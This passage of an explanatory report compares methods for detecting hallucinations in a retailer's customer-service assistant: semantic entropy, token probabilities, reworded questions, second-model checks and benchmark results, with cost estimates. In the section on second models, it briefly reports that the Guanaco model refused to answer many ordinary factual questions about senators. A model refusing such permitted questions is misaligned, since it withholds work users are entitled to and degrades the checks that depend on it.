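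Two more methods learn from labelled answers. Gated uses semantic entropy when the answers fall into several groups by meaning, and a classifier based on token probabilities when they all fall into one. Stacked gives both semantic entropy and token probabilities to a single classifier for every question. Most of the datasets had 154 to 200 labelled questions, far fewer than the tens of thousands of answers that HALT needed.

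The AUROCs for GPT-5.4 were:

| Dataset | Standard semantic entropy | Von Neumann entropy | TopK | CoCoA | Stacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.721 | 0.580 | 0.714 |
| Ambiguous questions (AmbigQA) | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.630 | 0.670 | 0.629 |
| Financial summaries | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.560 | 0.694 | 0.630 |
| Questions combining several facts (HotpotQA) | 0.624 | 0.668 | 0.709 | 0.681 | 0.720 |
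| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.745 | 0.621 | 0.660 |
| Questions on long documents | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.685 | 0.725 | 0.625 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.812 | 0.770 | 0.808 |

The CoCoA column shows the version that adds up uncertainty over the whole answer, and the Stacked column shows the version with spectral features, which describe the pattern of similarities between answers.

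Standard semantic entropy performs about as well as guessing on four of the seven datasets, well below the 0.790 that Farquhar and colleagues reported. The newer model may be one reason, but the BNY team also used different questions and grouped answers by embedding similarity rather than entailment, and we can't tell from the table alone which of these differences lowered the scores.

Token probabilities help on most datasets, but no method is best everywhere. Some version of Stacked was best or tied for best in 11 of the 26 combinations of model and dataset, and within 0.05 of the best AUROC in 20. On every dataset, the leading method's confidence interval overlapped with that of at least one competitor. Results on the long-document questions are especially uncertain because that set has only 30 entries.

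Token probabilities also miss some hallucinations when repeated answers agree. Among questions whose answers all fell into one group, hallucinations had a higher median TopK score than sound answers on six of the seven datasets. But depending on the dataset, 21% to 56% of these hallucinations scored below the median for sound answers, because the model had assigned high probabilities to the words of the false answer it repeated.

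The best method also depends on how many false alarms the retailer can accept. The BNY team compared recall at false-positive rates from 1% to 15%. At rates from 1% to 3%, TopK had the highest recall on AmbigQA and HotpotQA, Stacked on the finance questions and SQuAD, and Gated on the cheques. At higher rates, CoCoA overtook TopK on AmbigQA.

Raising the rate from 5% to 15% caught many more hallucinations in the finance questions, SQuAD and the cheques, but hardly any more in the financial summaries or long documents. On the retailer's traffic, the same change would add 970 false alarms a day. The retailer should therefore check on its own labelled answers whether the higher rate catches more hallucinations.

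Turning on reasoning can reverse how a token-probability score relates to correctness. In Althoubi's tests, answers with a high log probability were more likely to be correct when reasoning was off and more likely to be wrong when it was on, although the model's weights were the same. A retailer that changes this setting has to test the score again.

### When sound answers vary

The opposite error occurs when a question has several right answers. AmbigQA includes a question about how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, and it accepts 6, 7, 12 and 15 because the number depends on the jurisdiction. A model may give a different one of these answers each time and still be correct.

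Customers often ask such questions. Someone who writes "How long do I have to return this?" may have a sale item, an ordinary order or a loyalty-scheme membership. If five of ten answers give 30 days, three give 14 and two give 60, the semantic entropy is 1.03. That is higher than the 0.90 for the sale kettle, even though each of these limits is right for some customer.

If the request doesn't make clear which limit applies, the assistant should ask which order the customer means. A high score can help find such conversations, but the retailer shouldn't count them as hallucinations without reading them.

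Raising the temperature doesn't reliably improve hallucination detection. On AmbigQA, the average AUROC of the Stacked methods fell from 0.700 at a temperature of 0.5 to 0.461 at 1.2. On HotpotQA, it rose from 0.634 to 0.706, as the share of questions whose answers all fell into one group dropped from 89% to 79%. So a temperature that reveals uncertainty on one kind of question can produce harmless variation on another.

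When errors are rare, even occasional variation in correct answers causes many false alarms. In Arana and colleagues' tests, the five samples disagreed in 99 cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 61 of them, so flagging every disagreement was right 62% of the time. But 19% of all the majority answers were wrong, compared with 3% of the retailer's answers. Flagging every disagreement caught 60% of the errors and flagged 9% of the correct answers. At those rates, the retailer would catch about 181 hallucinated answers a day and flag about 880 correct ones, so only 17% of its flags would be right.

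### Cost and delay

Each additional answer costs the retailer 1.6 cents at the prices used earlier, not counting thinking tokens. The table shows how cost and delay grow with the number of repeats. The last two columns use made-up rates, assuming that a false answer has a 90% chance of returning on each repeat and that one answer in 20 is slow to arrive.

| Repeats (N) | Extra answers a day | Cost a day | Chance that the false answer returns every time | Chance that at least one repeat is slow |
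|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30,000 | $480 | 73% | 14% |
| 5 | 50,000 | $800 | 59% | 23% |
| 10 | 100,000 | $1,600 | 35% | 40% |
| 20 | 200,000 | $3,200 | 12% | 64% |

More repeats help most when the model usually, but not always, repeats its error. If a false answer has only a 50% chance of returning each time, five repeats will all match it just 3% of the time, so more repeats would add little. The BNY team tested 3 to 20 answers and found that ten gave the highest average AUROC on the text datasets, but the best number varied by dataset.

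A customer who waits for the check has to wait for the slowest repeat and then for the software to compare the answers. Testing entailment in both directions takes 18 calls for ten answers that all agree and up to 90 if they all differ. A small entailment model can handle these calls cheaply, but prompting a language model instead adds noticeably to the bill.

Arana and colleagues suggest stopping early to save money. Stopping at the first disagreement would save the retailer little, however, because most of its answers are sound, and for most sound answers the software would draw all N samples without finding a disagreement.

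In Scientific American's *Can One Chatbot Catch Another's Lies?*, the AI researcher Andreas Kirsch says semantic entropy is worth the extra expense. Whether that holds for the retailer depends on how many of its hallucinations change when the same request is repeated. It can find out by collecting 100 known wrong answers and repeating the request behind each one ten times, which costs $16.

It can also avoid repeating every request. If its 10,000 daily answers concern only 1,000 different questions, asked under the same rules and with the same pages attached, repeating each question ten times costs $160 a day instead of $1,600. The software can then compare every customer's answer with the groups for that question, and flag the 21-day answer when most of the repeats gave 30 days.

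## Rewording the question or asking a second model

In the coat example, a customer asks "How long do I have to return a coat?" and the assistant answers "60 days", although the limit fell to 30 days last spring. The retailer repeats the request ten times and gets 60 days every time, so repetition does not reveal this self-consistent error.

Other active checks change the request or send it to a different model. Whether they catch the wrong answer about the coat depends on why the assistant gives it. The customer's wording may lead the model to the old limit, while another wording would lead it to the new one. The model may have learned the old limit so firmly that rewording the question doesn't change the answer. Or the retailer's software may still attach last year's returns page, in which case the model's answer correctly reflects that page.

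### Asking equivalent questions

*SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of an error that depends on the wording of the question. When a model was asked several times whether 3691 is a prime number, it kept answering no and wrongly gave 7 as a divisor. When the same model was asked whether 3691 can only be divided by 1 and itself, it correctly answered yes.

One program prompts a language model for ten rewordings of the original question. It uses a second prompt to compare each rewording with the original and drops any with a different meaning. The target model answers the rest. A language model then compares each new question and answer with the original pair. The comparison includes the questions because the answers alone can mislead. For example, "No" in reply to "Is it too late to return a coat after 45 days?" agrees with a return limit of 60 days but contradicts a limit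 of 30.

The score is the share of new pairs that don't match the original. If four of the ten rewordings get the answer 30 days, the coat answer scores 0.4. As with repetition, the score doesn't show which limit is right.

Replacing ten plain repeats with ten rewordings raised the AUROC from 0.659 to 0.994 on 500 questions about prime numbers, and from 0.561 to 0.997 on 500 questions about US senators. These figures overstate the benefit. Every number in the first set is prime, so a model that said yes to every rewording would get a perfect score without knowing anything about primes. Zhang and colleagues also wrote the false answers themselves. On open questions, where GPT-3.5 wrote the answers and people checked them, the AUROC rose less, from 0.742 to 0.813 on HotpotQA and from 0.705 to 0.772 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Most of the gain came from the first five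 rewordings, and the team suggests using two to four to save money.

### Wording still matters for the strongest models

GPT-3.5 is an old model, but *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in current ones. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The questions came in families of four, with one original and three close variants that, for example, changed names or reordered clauses. Each model answered every question six times.

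The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The stricter measure is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which makes 16 answers. If c_j is the number of correct answers in six tries at question j, the chance for one family is

∏ C(c_j, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from n. A model with 23 correct answers out of 24 gets 5/15, or one third, for that family. By this measure, the five best models averaged 86%.

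Repetition alone would have revealed little about the top model, GPT-6.2 Astra. It failed at least one of four tries on 2.5% of the questions and all four on 2.1%, so when it failed a question, it usually failed every time. The variants revealed more. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had just one failed question, and the model answered the other three correctly on every try.

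Some variants may change a detail that changes the right answer, so they are not pure rewordings. The retailer's nearest equivalent is to ask about both a jumper and a coat when the same limit applies to both. The questions are also unusually hard for models, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one model had failed. Misread images caused 73% of the wrong answers. On the families without images, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on the strict measure, so a text assistant should make fewer such errors, but will probably still make some.

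### Restating and negating the answer

Software testers have a name for rules such as "equivalent questions should get equivalent answers". They call them metamorphic relations. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write such a rule as

R_i(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_o(f(x₁), f(x₂)).

If two inputs to a system are related in a certain way, the outputs must be related in a certain way too. For example, a number and its negative have the same square, so a tester who gets two different squares knows that at least one is wrong, even without knowing the correct square.

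Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations*, apply such rules to the answer. Their method, MetaQA, prompts the target model to write several restatements and several negations of its answer. It then prompts the model to check each statement separately, with "Yes", "No" or "Not sure" as the possible outputs. If the answer is true, the restatements are true and the negations are false. A "No" for a restatement or a "Yes" for a negation therefore counts as 1, "Not sure" counts as 0.5, and anything else counts as 0. MetaQA averages these values and flags the answer if the resulting score is at least 0.5.

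For the coat, one restatement might be "Customers can send a coat back for up to 60 days" and one negation "The limit for returning a coat is not 60 days". Suppose there are five of each, and the model rejects three restatements, accepts two negations and gives no definite verdict on another negation. The score is (3 + 2 + 0.5)/10 = 0.55, so MetaQA flags the answer.

This can work where repetition fails, because a model may reject a false statement it would produce itself. In one of the paper's examples, a model says that people use about 10% of their brains. SelfCheckGPT scores this answer 0.2 and MetaQA scores it 0.75. But if the assistant has firmly learned the old limit for coats, it will accept every restatement and reject every negation, and the score will be 0.

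Yang and colleagues recommend ten variants, which takes 12 extra calls, two to write the variants and ten to judge them. With GPT-4o, MetaQA used about 15 times as many tokens as answering the question, and 16% fewer than SelfCheckGPT. The team tested MetaQA on 1,582 questions from TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), HotpotQA and FreshQA (facts that may change over time). With GPT-4o, its average F1 was 0.584, compared with 0.403 for SelfCheckGPT. MetaQA also did better with the three other models tested. The comparison probably overstates MetaQA's advantage, because the team mentions temperatures of 0.1 and 0.5, while SelfCheckGPT was designed for samples drawn at a temperature of 1.

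On TruthfulQA, GPT-4o hallucinated in 18% of its answers. MetaQA caught 46% of these hallucinations, and 74% of its flags were correct, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 3.6% of the sound answers. At the same detection and false-positive rates, the retailer would catch 138 of its 300 daily hallucinations and flag about 345 sound answers, so 29% of the flags would be correct.

A model can make mistakes when it writes the variants. Asked to negate the claim that people use only 10% of their brains, one model wrote that people leave 90% of their brains unused. The two statements agree, so a model that accepts both is consistent, but MetaQA counts accepting both as a sign of hallucination.

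In a related check, *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) compares a model's normal answer with one that expresses doubt ("I am not sure but it could be") or certainty ("It must be"). In one example, the model gives a plaintiff's year of birth as 1839 in its normal answer and 1845 in its doubtful one, but the correct year is 1813.

### Working backwards from the answer

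A checker can also turn the answer back into a question. In *InterrogateLLM*, Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues (2024) give a model some answers, each followed by its question, then the new answer, and ask it to supply the missing question. They do this five times and measure the average cosine similarity between the reconstructed questions and the original. Low similarity suggests a hallucination.

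They tested this on questions about film casts, book authors and publication years, and national capitals. On GPT-3's answers about films, InterrogateLLM had a balanced accuracy of 74%, compared with 68% for SelfCheckGPT. The method suits film questions because a list of actors identifies a film, and a false list tends to lead to a different one. The coat answer contains no such clue. A model will reconstruct "How long do I have to return a coat?" from "You have 60 days to return a coat", and it would reconstruct the same question from the correct answer, so InterrogateLLM would pass both.

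In *Consistency Is the Key*, Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025) instead ask about single facts. Their method, CONFACTCHECK, marks the names, dates and numbers in an answer and uses a small model to write a question about each. The target model or another model answers these questions, and an LLM judge compares the replies with the original facts. In the paper's example, a text lists Argentina's World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2006. When asked for the years, the model gives 2022 instead of 2006, so the method flags that fact. For the coat, the question might be "Within how many days can a customer return a coat?", and the method would flag the answer if the reply were 30.

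A second step needs token probabilities. If the five most likely tokens in a matching reply have roughly equal probabilities, the method treats the fact as hallucinated despite the match. With Llama 3.1 on WebQA, a set of simple factual questions, this step raised the AUC-PR from 0.56 to 0.66. A retailer whose API returns no probabilities has to skip this step or put the questions to an open model.

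CONFACTCHECK needed an average of 3.8 calls per answer on Natural Questions, which would be 38,000 calls a day for the retailer. Gupta and colleagues compared it with the prompted variant of SelfCheckGPT, which drew 20 samples, using two models on three question-answering datasets and a set of biographies. Of the eight comparisons, CONFACTCHECK had the higher AUC-PR in three, the lower in four, and tied in one. Its advantage is mainly that it needs fewer calls and less time. With Llama 3.1, it took 9.5 seconds per answer, compared with 13.4 for SelfCheckGPT.

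The scores, between 0.66 and 0.86, are less impressive than they look. In a separate test with the smallest Phi-3 model, CONFACTCHECK scored 0.69 on Natural Questions, where guessing would score about 0.65. Picking random words as "key facts" also worked almost as well as picking names, dates and numbers.

CONFACTCHECK flagged one answer because of a false date. The model had correctly named the Eisenhower Executive Office Building but added that it was built in 1952, when construction had ended in 1888. The benchmark counted the answer as correct, so the flag was reported as a failure, but the retailer would want this error flagged.

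### Rewordings that change the meaning

Rewording causes false alarms when the new question has a different right answer. "How long do I have to return a coat?" and "How long does it take to get my money back for a coat?" look similar, but the first is about the return limit and the second is about processing the refund. A reworded question can also lose a condition. The correct answer for a customer in the loyalty scheme is 60 days, but a question that CONFACTCHECK writes from the answer alone would leave out the membership and wrongly get the reply "30 days". The retailer therefore has to send the customer's details and the attached page with every reworded question.

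In the largest study of this problem, Cho and colleagues applied 36 metamorphic relations to GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2 in 561,267 tests. The tasks included question answering and judging whether a text is positive or negative, and the changes to the input ranged from swapped letters to full paraphrases. On average, 18% of the tests violated the expected relation. The team checked 937 of these violations by hand and found that only about 60% were real faults.

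*From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) gives three reasons for the false alarms. A change to the input can accidentally alter its meaning, as when a misspelling produces another word. Two different outputs can both be acceptable. The program that compares the outputs also makes mistakes because it relies on a similarity score.

If 18% of tests report a violation and 40% of those reports are false, about 7% of all tests raise a false alarm. At that rate, testing each of the retailer's answers with one rewording would produce about 700 false alarms a day, more than twice the number of hallucinated answers. The retailer can get fewer false alarms than this by choosing its rewordings carefully, since some of the 36 relations were much more reliable than others.

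More rewordings produce more false flags if a single disagreement is enough to flag an answer. Suppose each rewording has an independent 5% chance of changing the meaning, and a changed meaning always leads to a different answer. With five rewordings, 23% of sound answers would be falsely flagged, or about 2,190 a day. Requiring at least two disagreements would reduce this to about 220 a day, but it would miss errors that only one rewording exposes.

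### When a second model helps

If the assistant has firmly learned the old limit, every reasonable rewording will still produce the answer "60 days". A second model may have learned the new limit, or may read the attached page more accurately. The second model is an extra resource, even in methods labelled zero-resource, because it brings knowledge from its own training and adds to the cost.

A second model helps only if it doesn't repeat the assistant's errors. Suppose each model answers 3% of the retailer's 10,000 daily questions wrongly. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about nine questions a day, and comparing their answers would expose nearly all of the assistant's 300 hallucinations. The comparison would expose none of them if the two models always made the same errors.

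Real models are somewhere in between. Suppose the second model repeats 120 of the assistant's 300 errors and is right about the other 180. It also makes 180 errors of its own where the assistant is right. The two models then disagree 360 times, and the assistant is wrong in half of those cases. If a weaker second model makes 1,000 errors, including the same 120, there are 1,060 disagreements. The check still catches 180 hallucinations, but the assistant is wrong in only 17% of the disagreements.

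Kelly and colleagues' results suggest that models share many weaknesses. In question families where at least three models failed, the hardest question accounted for 61% of the failures on average. If each model had failed on a random question, that share would have been 43%. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with few failures on the other three. Two models that fail the same question may still give different wrong answers, so comparing their answers could catch some of these cases. LLM judges can also share mistakes.

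In Zhang and colleagues' tests, using a second model sometimes improved detection and sometimes worsened it. On HotpotQA, the AUROC was 0.813 when GPT-3.5 answered the rewordings and 0.880 when another model, Guanaco, answered them. On Natural Questions, the same change lowered the AUROC from 0.772 to 0.727. In a test that contained only false answers about senators, the rewordings alone caught 97% of them. Adding Guanaco's answers to the score reduced this to 86%. The team attributes the drop to Guanaco's refusal to answer many of the questions.

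A second model also can't correct an outdated page. If the attached returns page still gives a limit of 60 days, both models will repeat it, so someone at the retailer has to compare the page with the current policy.

### Consulting the second model only in doubtful cases

Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, estimated how well hallucinations could be detected from one model's repeated answers before they turned to a second model. They drew ten answers to each question and used an entailment model to score every pair. They trained a neural network to predict hallucinations from these scores. Because the network learned from labelled examples, its performance approximates the best any method could do with the scores. The best existing methods already came close to that performance, so a better formula for using the same scores would add little.

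A second model adds new information. To measure disagreement, Xue and colleagues use

D = 1 − (average entailment score over all pairs).

D_self compares the target model's answers with one another, and D_cross compares them with the second model's answers. With Llama 3 70B as the second model, combining the two measures raised the AUROC by up to about 0.1 on two datasets and 0.07 on a third. Even a second model weaker than the target could help.

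To save money, their program checks D_self first. It passes the answer if D_self is below a lower threshold and flags it if D_self is above an upper one. It queries the second model only when D_self is between the two, and then decides by D_cross. In the earlier sale kettle example, six of ten answers gave 30 days, three gave 14 and one gave 21. If matching answers score 1 and others 0, D_self is 0.54. This is between made-up thresholds of 0.1 and 0.6, so the program queries the second model. If all ten of that model's answers are 14 days, D_cross is 0.7. With a D_cross threshold of 0.5, the program flags the answer.

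All ten repeats of the coat question give the answer 60 days, so D_self is 0 and the program passes the answer without asking the second model. Skipping the second model saves money, but it leaves consistent errors unchecked, which repetition can't detect.

The savings are also modest, because the second model had to answer between 72% and 86.5% of the questions, depending on the dataset, to keep 95% of the improvement. The tests used older open models, and the team chose the thresholds using 400 labelled questions, so the retailer would have to find its own thresholds, and its doubtful range might be narrower.

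To catch errors the assistant repeats, it makes more sense to ask the second model every question once. If the two models cost the same to use, this costs $160 a day. Xue and colleagues' first stage alone, with ten repeats per question, would cost $1,600 a day.

### Combining rewordings with several models

*Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (Goel, Schwartz and Qi, 2025) presents FINCH-ZK, a system that combines both ideas. It rewrites the question in several ways, such as rephrasing it, breaking it into parts or asking for step-by-step reasoning, and sends each version to a randomly chosen model. A judge then compares each sentence of the original answer with every new answer and labels the sentence accurate (0), neutral (0.5) or contradicted (1). The sentence's score is the weighted average of these labels, and the system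 flags the whole answer if any sentence scores high enough.

If three models give 30 days and one gives 60, the coat sentence scores 0.75 with equal weights. For long answers, recall fell from 53% to 32% when the judge assessed each answer as a whole instead of sentence by sentence.

On the 847 questions and answers in FELM, FINCH-ZK had an F1 of 65.1 out of 100, compared with 62.0 for SelfCheckGPT. FINCH-ZK scored higher because it raised fewer false alarms. Its precision was 84%, compared with 74% for SelfCheckGPT, while both had a recall of about 53%.

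When Goel and colleagues used only Claude 4 Sonnet for the new answers, the F1 fell by 3.1 points to 62.0. FELM dates from 2023, before Claude 4 Sonnet existed, so Claude was already a second model. The test therefore compares one outside model with several, and doesn't directly measure what using other models contributes. The drop is also not much larger than the effect of changing the number of new answers, which moved the F1 between 64.5 and 66.7.

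### Cost and choice of checks

The table counts the calls for one answer, using the settings above. The costs differ more than the call counts do, because a reworded question needs the returns page and a yes-or-no comparison may not.

| Check | Extra calls per answer | What has to happen for it to catch the coat answer |
|---|---|---|
| SAC3, ten rewordings, no second model | 31: one to write them, ten to check them, ten answers, ten comparisons | Enough rewordings get the answer 30 days |
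| MetaQA, ten variants | 12 | The assistant rejects restatements of its answer or accepts negations |
| InterrogateLLM | 5 | It can't, because 30 and 60 days lead to the same question |
| CONFACTCHECK | 3.8 on average | A direct question about the limit gets the answer 30 days |
| Xue and colleagues | 10 repeats, plus 10 answers from a second model in doubtful cases | The repeats disagree, which they don't |
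| FINCH-ZK | One per new answer, plus the judge's comparisons | Enough of the other models' answers give 30 days |

The retailer can reduce cost and false alarms by preparing rewordings in advance. Terragni points out that testers can define a metamorphic relation once and reuse it in any number of tests. He recommends starting with five to ten relations and tracking how often the system breaks them, especially after a change to the model or prompt. The retailer could take its 100 most common questions, write three rewordings of each and have someone who knows the returns policy remove any that change the meaning. Running these 300 questions costs $4.80 at the assistant's prices, so the retailer could do it every day.

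Rarer questions would still need automatic rewordings or a second model. If there are again only 1,000 different questions a day, having a second model answer each one once costs $16 a day. The software can pass any disagreement between the second model's answers and those given to customers to a reviewer.

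## How detectors score on benchmarks and on real conversations

Most of the scores in the previous sections come from the teams that developed the methods, and each team chose its own models, questions and rule for deciding which answers were wrong. A fair comparison has to run all the detectors on the same answers. The retailer also needs to know whether the results hold for real customers' conversations, which are quite different from a benchmark.

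### Sixteen detectors on the same answers

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets. Four open models, two Llama and two Qwen, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, answered every question once and then five more times at a temperature of 1. All the detectors scored the same stored answers. The table shows the AUROC at each level of access, averaged over the four models.

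| Task | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions (8 datasets) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Summaries | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Mathematics (2 datasets) | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Science | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Computer code (2 datasets) | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Use of software tools | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Questions in many languages | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
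| All 17 datasets | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

On average, token probabilities add 0.02 to the AUROC, and internal states add almost nothing more. A retailer that sees only text therefore loses little on average, but its assistant answers from retrieved documents, where black-box detectors average an AUROC of only 0.61.

The averages hide large differences between detectors. SAPLMA, a classifier that reads the target model's internal states, reached 0.93 on tool use with Llama 3.1 8B, while another white-box method, CCS, reached 0.53. Li and colleagues trained SAPLMA on labelled answers from the same dataset, using 60% of each dataset for training, so its score shows what is possible after someone has labelled many answers of the same kind. Among the black-box methods, the weakest was to ask the target model how confident it was. With Llama 3.2 3B, it averaged 0.58, against 0.68 and 0.69 for two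 versions of SelfCheckGPT. Simply measuring how much the wording of the repeated answers overlapped also reached 0.69.

A detector that works on one task can fail on another. With Llama 3.1 8B, the version of SelfCheckGPT that uses an entailment model scored 0.81 on mathematics and 0.53 on science. Scores can also vary widely with the target model. Perplexity, which measures how improbable an answer's words are under the target model, scored 0.83 on tool use with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.66 with Llama 3.2 3B.

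Li and colleagues also timed how long each detector took to check 100 answers, including the time for generating any repeats. Methods that need repeated answers always took longer, but they were not always better. With Llama 3.2 3B, perplexity needs only the original answer and scored 0.71 on questions, the same as the best black-box method with five repeats. On answers from retrieved documents, perplexity scored 0.62 and the best black-box method 0.61. On computer code, however, perplexity scored 0.54, while the overlap between repeats scored 0.72. If the retailer's API returns token probabilities, testing perplexity before generating repeated answers makes sense.

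The comparison of 16 detectors doesn't include a separate LLM judge, which is probably the easiest check for the retailer to set up. GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers by comparing them with reference answers, even for computer code, where running the program would be a better test. Li and colleagues then dropped every answer in which the model said it didn't know. The retailer's detector would have to score those answers too, and it may raise false alarms on them.

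The lowest scores also look slightly too good. Of the study's more than 500 results by detector, task and model, over 30 are between 0.50 and 0.52, but none is below 0.50. Detectors that do no better than guessing normally score on both sides of 0.50. This could be because the software reversed a detector's scores wherever that improved the result, which the retailer could not do without labelled answers.

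### How the labelling rule changes the score

Many studies decide which answers are wrong by using ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording that was originally meant for summaries. It finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference answer. If this series has L words, the score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where P = L / (words in the answer) and R = L / (words in the reference).

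Answers with a ROUGE-L score below 0.3 usually count as hallucinated. Suppose the reference answer is "30 days" and the assistant writes "You can return the kettle within 30 days of the delivery date". The answer has 12 words and shares two with the reference, so precision is 1/6, recall is 1 and the score is 0.29, which means this correct answer counts as hallucinated. The false answer "14 days" shares one of its two words with the reference, so it scores 0.5 and counts as correct.

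*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) compared hallucination labels from ROUGE-L and GPT-4o-mini on answers by Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to three sets of factual questions. Three people also checked 200 of Mistral's answers, chosen to include many on which the two methods disagreed. Both methods found 96% of the answers that people considered hallucinated, but people agreed with only 40% of ROUGE-L's hallucination labels, compared with 74% of GPT-4o-mini's. The sample was unusually difficult, so GPT-4o-mini probably does better on ordinary answers. Its mistakes still matter here because it also produced the labels in OpenHalDet.

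Changing the labeling method changed the detectors' scores considerably. On Mistral's answers to Natural Questions, the AUROC of perplexity fell from 0.852 with ROUGE-L labels to 0.584 with GPT-4o-mini labels. The paper reports a 45.9% drop because it divides the difference by the lower score, but the drop relative to the ROUGE-L score is 31%.

The ranking also changed. With ROUGE-L labels, eRank, a white-box method, was the best of six detectors at 0.925, and semantic entropy was fourth at 0.836. With GPT-4o-mini labels, semantic entropy came first at 0.729 and eRank second at 0.678. The effect varied by model, and on Llama's answers the average AUROC of semantic entropy rose slightly, from 0.751 to 0.760.

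Answer length explains part of the problem. ROUGE-L gives long answers low scores even when they are correct, so any detector that reacts to length appears to detect hallucinations. Janiak and colleagues repeated sentences in Mistral's answers without adding information. After four repetitions, the AUROC on Natural Questions rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

But length is also a real clue, because wrong answers tended to be longer. With GPT-4o-mini labels and a prompt that included five example answers, the average length of ten repeated answers had an AUROC of 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral. Semantic entropy, computed from the same kind of repeated answers, reached 0.773 and 0.732. The retailer should compare any detector with a simple word count, because a detector that does no better isn't worth paying for.

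Two studies can score the same detector differently even if the same model labels the answers. On Llama 3.1 8B's answers, semantic entropy averaged 0.760 in *The Illusion of Progress* and 0.625 on the question-answering datasets in OpenHalDet. The datasets differ, and OpenHalDet used five repeats instead of ten. *The Illusion of Progress* also counted refusals as hallucinations, while OpenHalDet did not. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines the other 20, its hallucination rate is 40% if refusals count as hallucinations and 25% if they are dropped.

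### Conversations with real users

Benchmark questions usually have one short answer, written in advance. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) introduces AuthenHallu, which tests detectors on ordinary use. It is built from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations from April to August 2023.

They kept only English conversations with exactly two questions and two answers, and removed unsafe content and very short or very long questions. They also excluded groups of questions that mainly asked for stories or code. This left about 25,600 conversations in 24 topic groups, from which they took the 400 closest to the centre of their group. The test therefore contains mostly typical questions and no long conversations.

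Annotators found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 answers, or 31.4%. Of these, 157 conflicted with facts, 85 with the user's request and 9 with the surrounding text. The 85 answers that conflicted with the request fall outside the definition used for the retailer. In one example, a user asks how to make a drug and the model describes the drug instead. The description may be true, but it doesn't answer the question. Without those 85 answers, the rate would be 21%.

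Only 9 of the 251 hallucinations (3.6%) fell into the third group, which were mainly contradictions within the conversation, so looking for contradictions alone is unlikely to find most errors. Longer conversations would give a model more chances to contradict itself, but detecting most of the errors in this test would still require outside knowledge or a comparison with the user's request.

The hallucination rate was 60% for mathematics questions and 60% for date questions. The retailer's customers often ask about dates, for example whether they can still return a kettle on Friday if it arrived on the 3rd. But the answers come from 25 models in use in 2023, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a current assistant hallucinates.

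Ren and colleagues then had six open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, judge the answers without any reference material. The best judge, Qwen3-32B, found 65% of the hallucinations, and 63% of the answers it flagged were hallucinations, giving an F1 of 63.9%. The weakest, Mistral 7B, had an F1 of 38.5%, lower than the 47.8% that flagging every answer would have given.

Combining judges didn't help, because they often made the same mistakes. Majority votes among three or five models reached an F1 of at most 62.7%. Showing the judges the first question and answer before they assessed the second raised Qwen3-32B's F1 to 64.3%, but lowered the F1 of the other five judges.

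These scores look less poor when compared with how well people agreed. Three annotators independently labelled the first 200 conversations, and one of them labelled the other 200 alone. For the first half, the team reports a Fleiss's kappa of 0.591. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If each annotator labelled 31.4% of the answers as hallucinated at random, two annotators would agree on 57% of them. A kappa of 0.591 then means that they actually agreed on about 82%. When one annotator's labels served as the correct ones, another annotator's F1 averaged 73.8%. The best judge was thus about ten points below a trained person, not 36 points below perfection.

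### Polite sentences as false alarms

The test most similar to the retailer's situation uses a chatbot that advises Indian consumers on complaints. The chatbot runs on Llama 3.1 8B and answers using retrieved legal documents. For *HalluDetect*, Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues (2025) collected 115 conversations between the chatbot and legal experts, averaging about seven turns and four hallucinations each.

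They first tried two existing detectors, LettuceDetect and HHEM 2.1, which check whether the supplied documents support an answer. LettuceDetect had a recall of 97% and HHEM 2.1 had a recall of 98%, but only 31% of LettuceDetect's flags and 28% of HHEM's were correct. LettuceDetect raised many false alarms here even though it had scored well on the RAGTruth benchmark, with an AUROC of 0.864.

The detectors flagged suggestions, common-sense remarks and questions to the customer, such as whether there was any evidence for the complaint. Questions aren't hallucinations, even though no legal document supports them. The retailer's detector could also flag "Is there anything else I can help you with?" If the assistant ends every answer with that question, the detector would then flag all 10,000 answers.

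Anaokar and colleagues built their own detector, HalluDetect, to avoid this. It retrieves twice as many documents as the chatbot used and summarises the earlier conversation. A language model then lists the statements that seem unsupported. In a second step, it rates the severity of each from 1 to 5, and the program drops everything below 4. In one conversation, the detector listed two unsupported phone numbers and an offer of further help. It rated the phone numbers 5 and the offer 1, so only the phone numbers stayed on the list.

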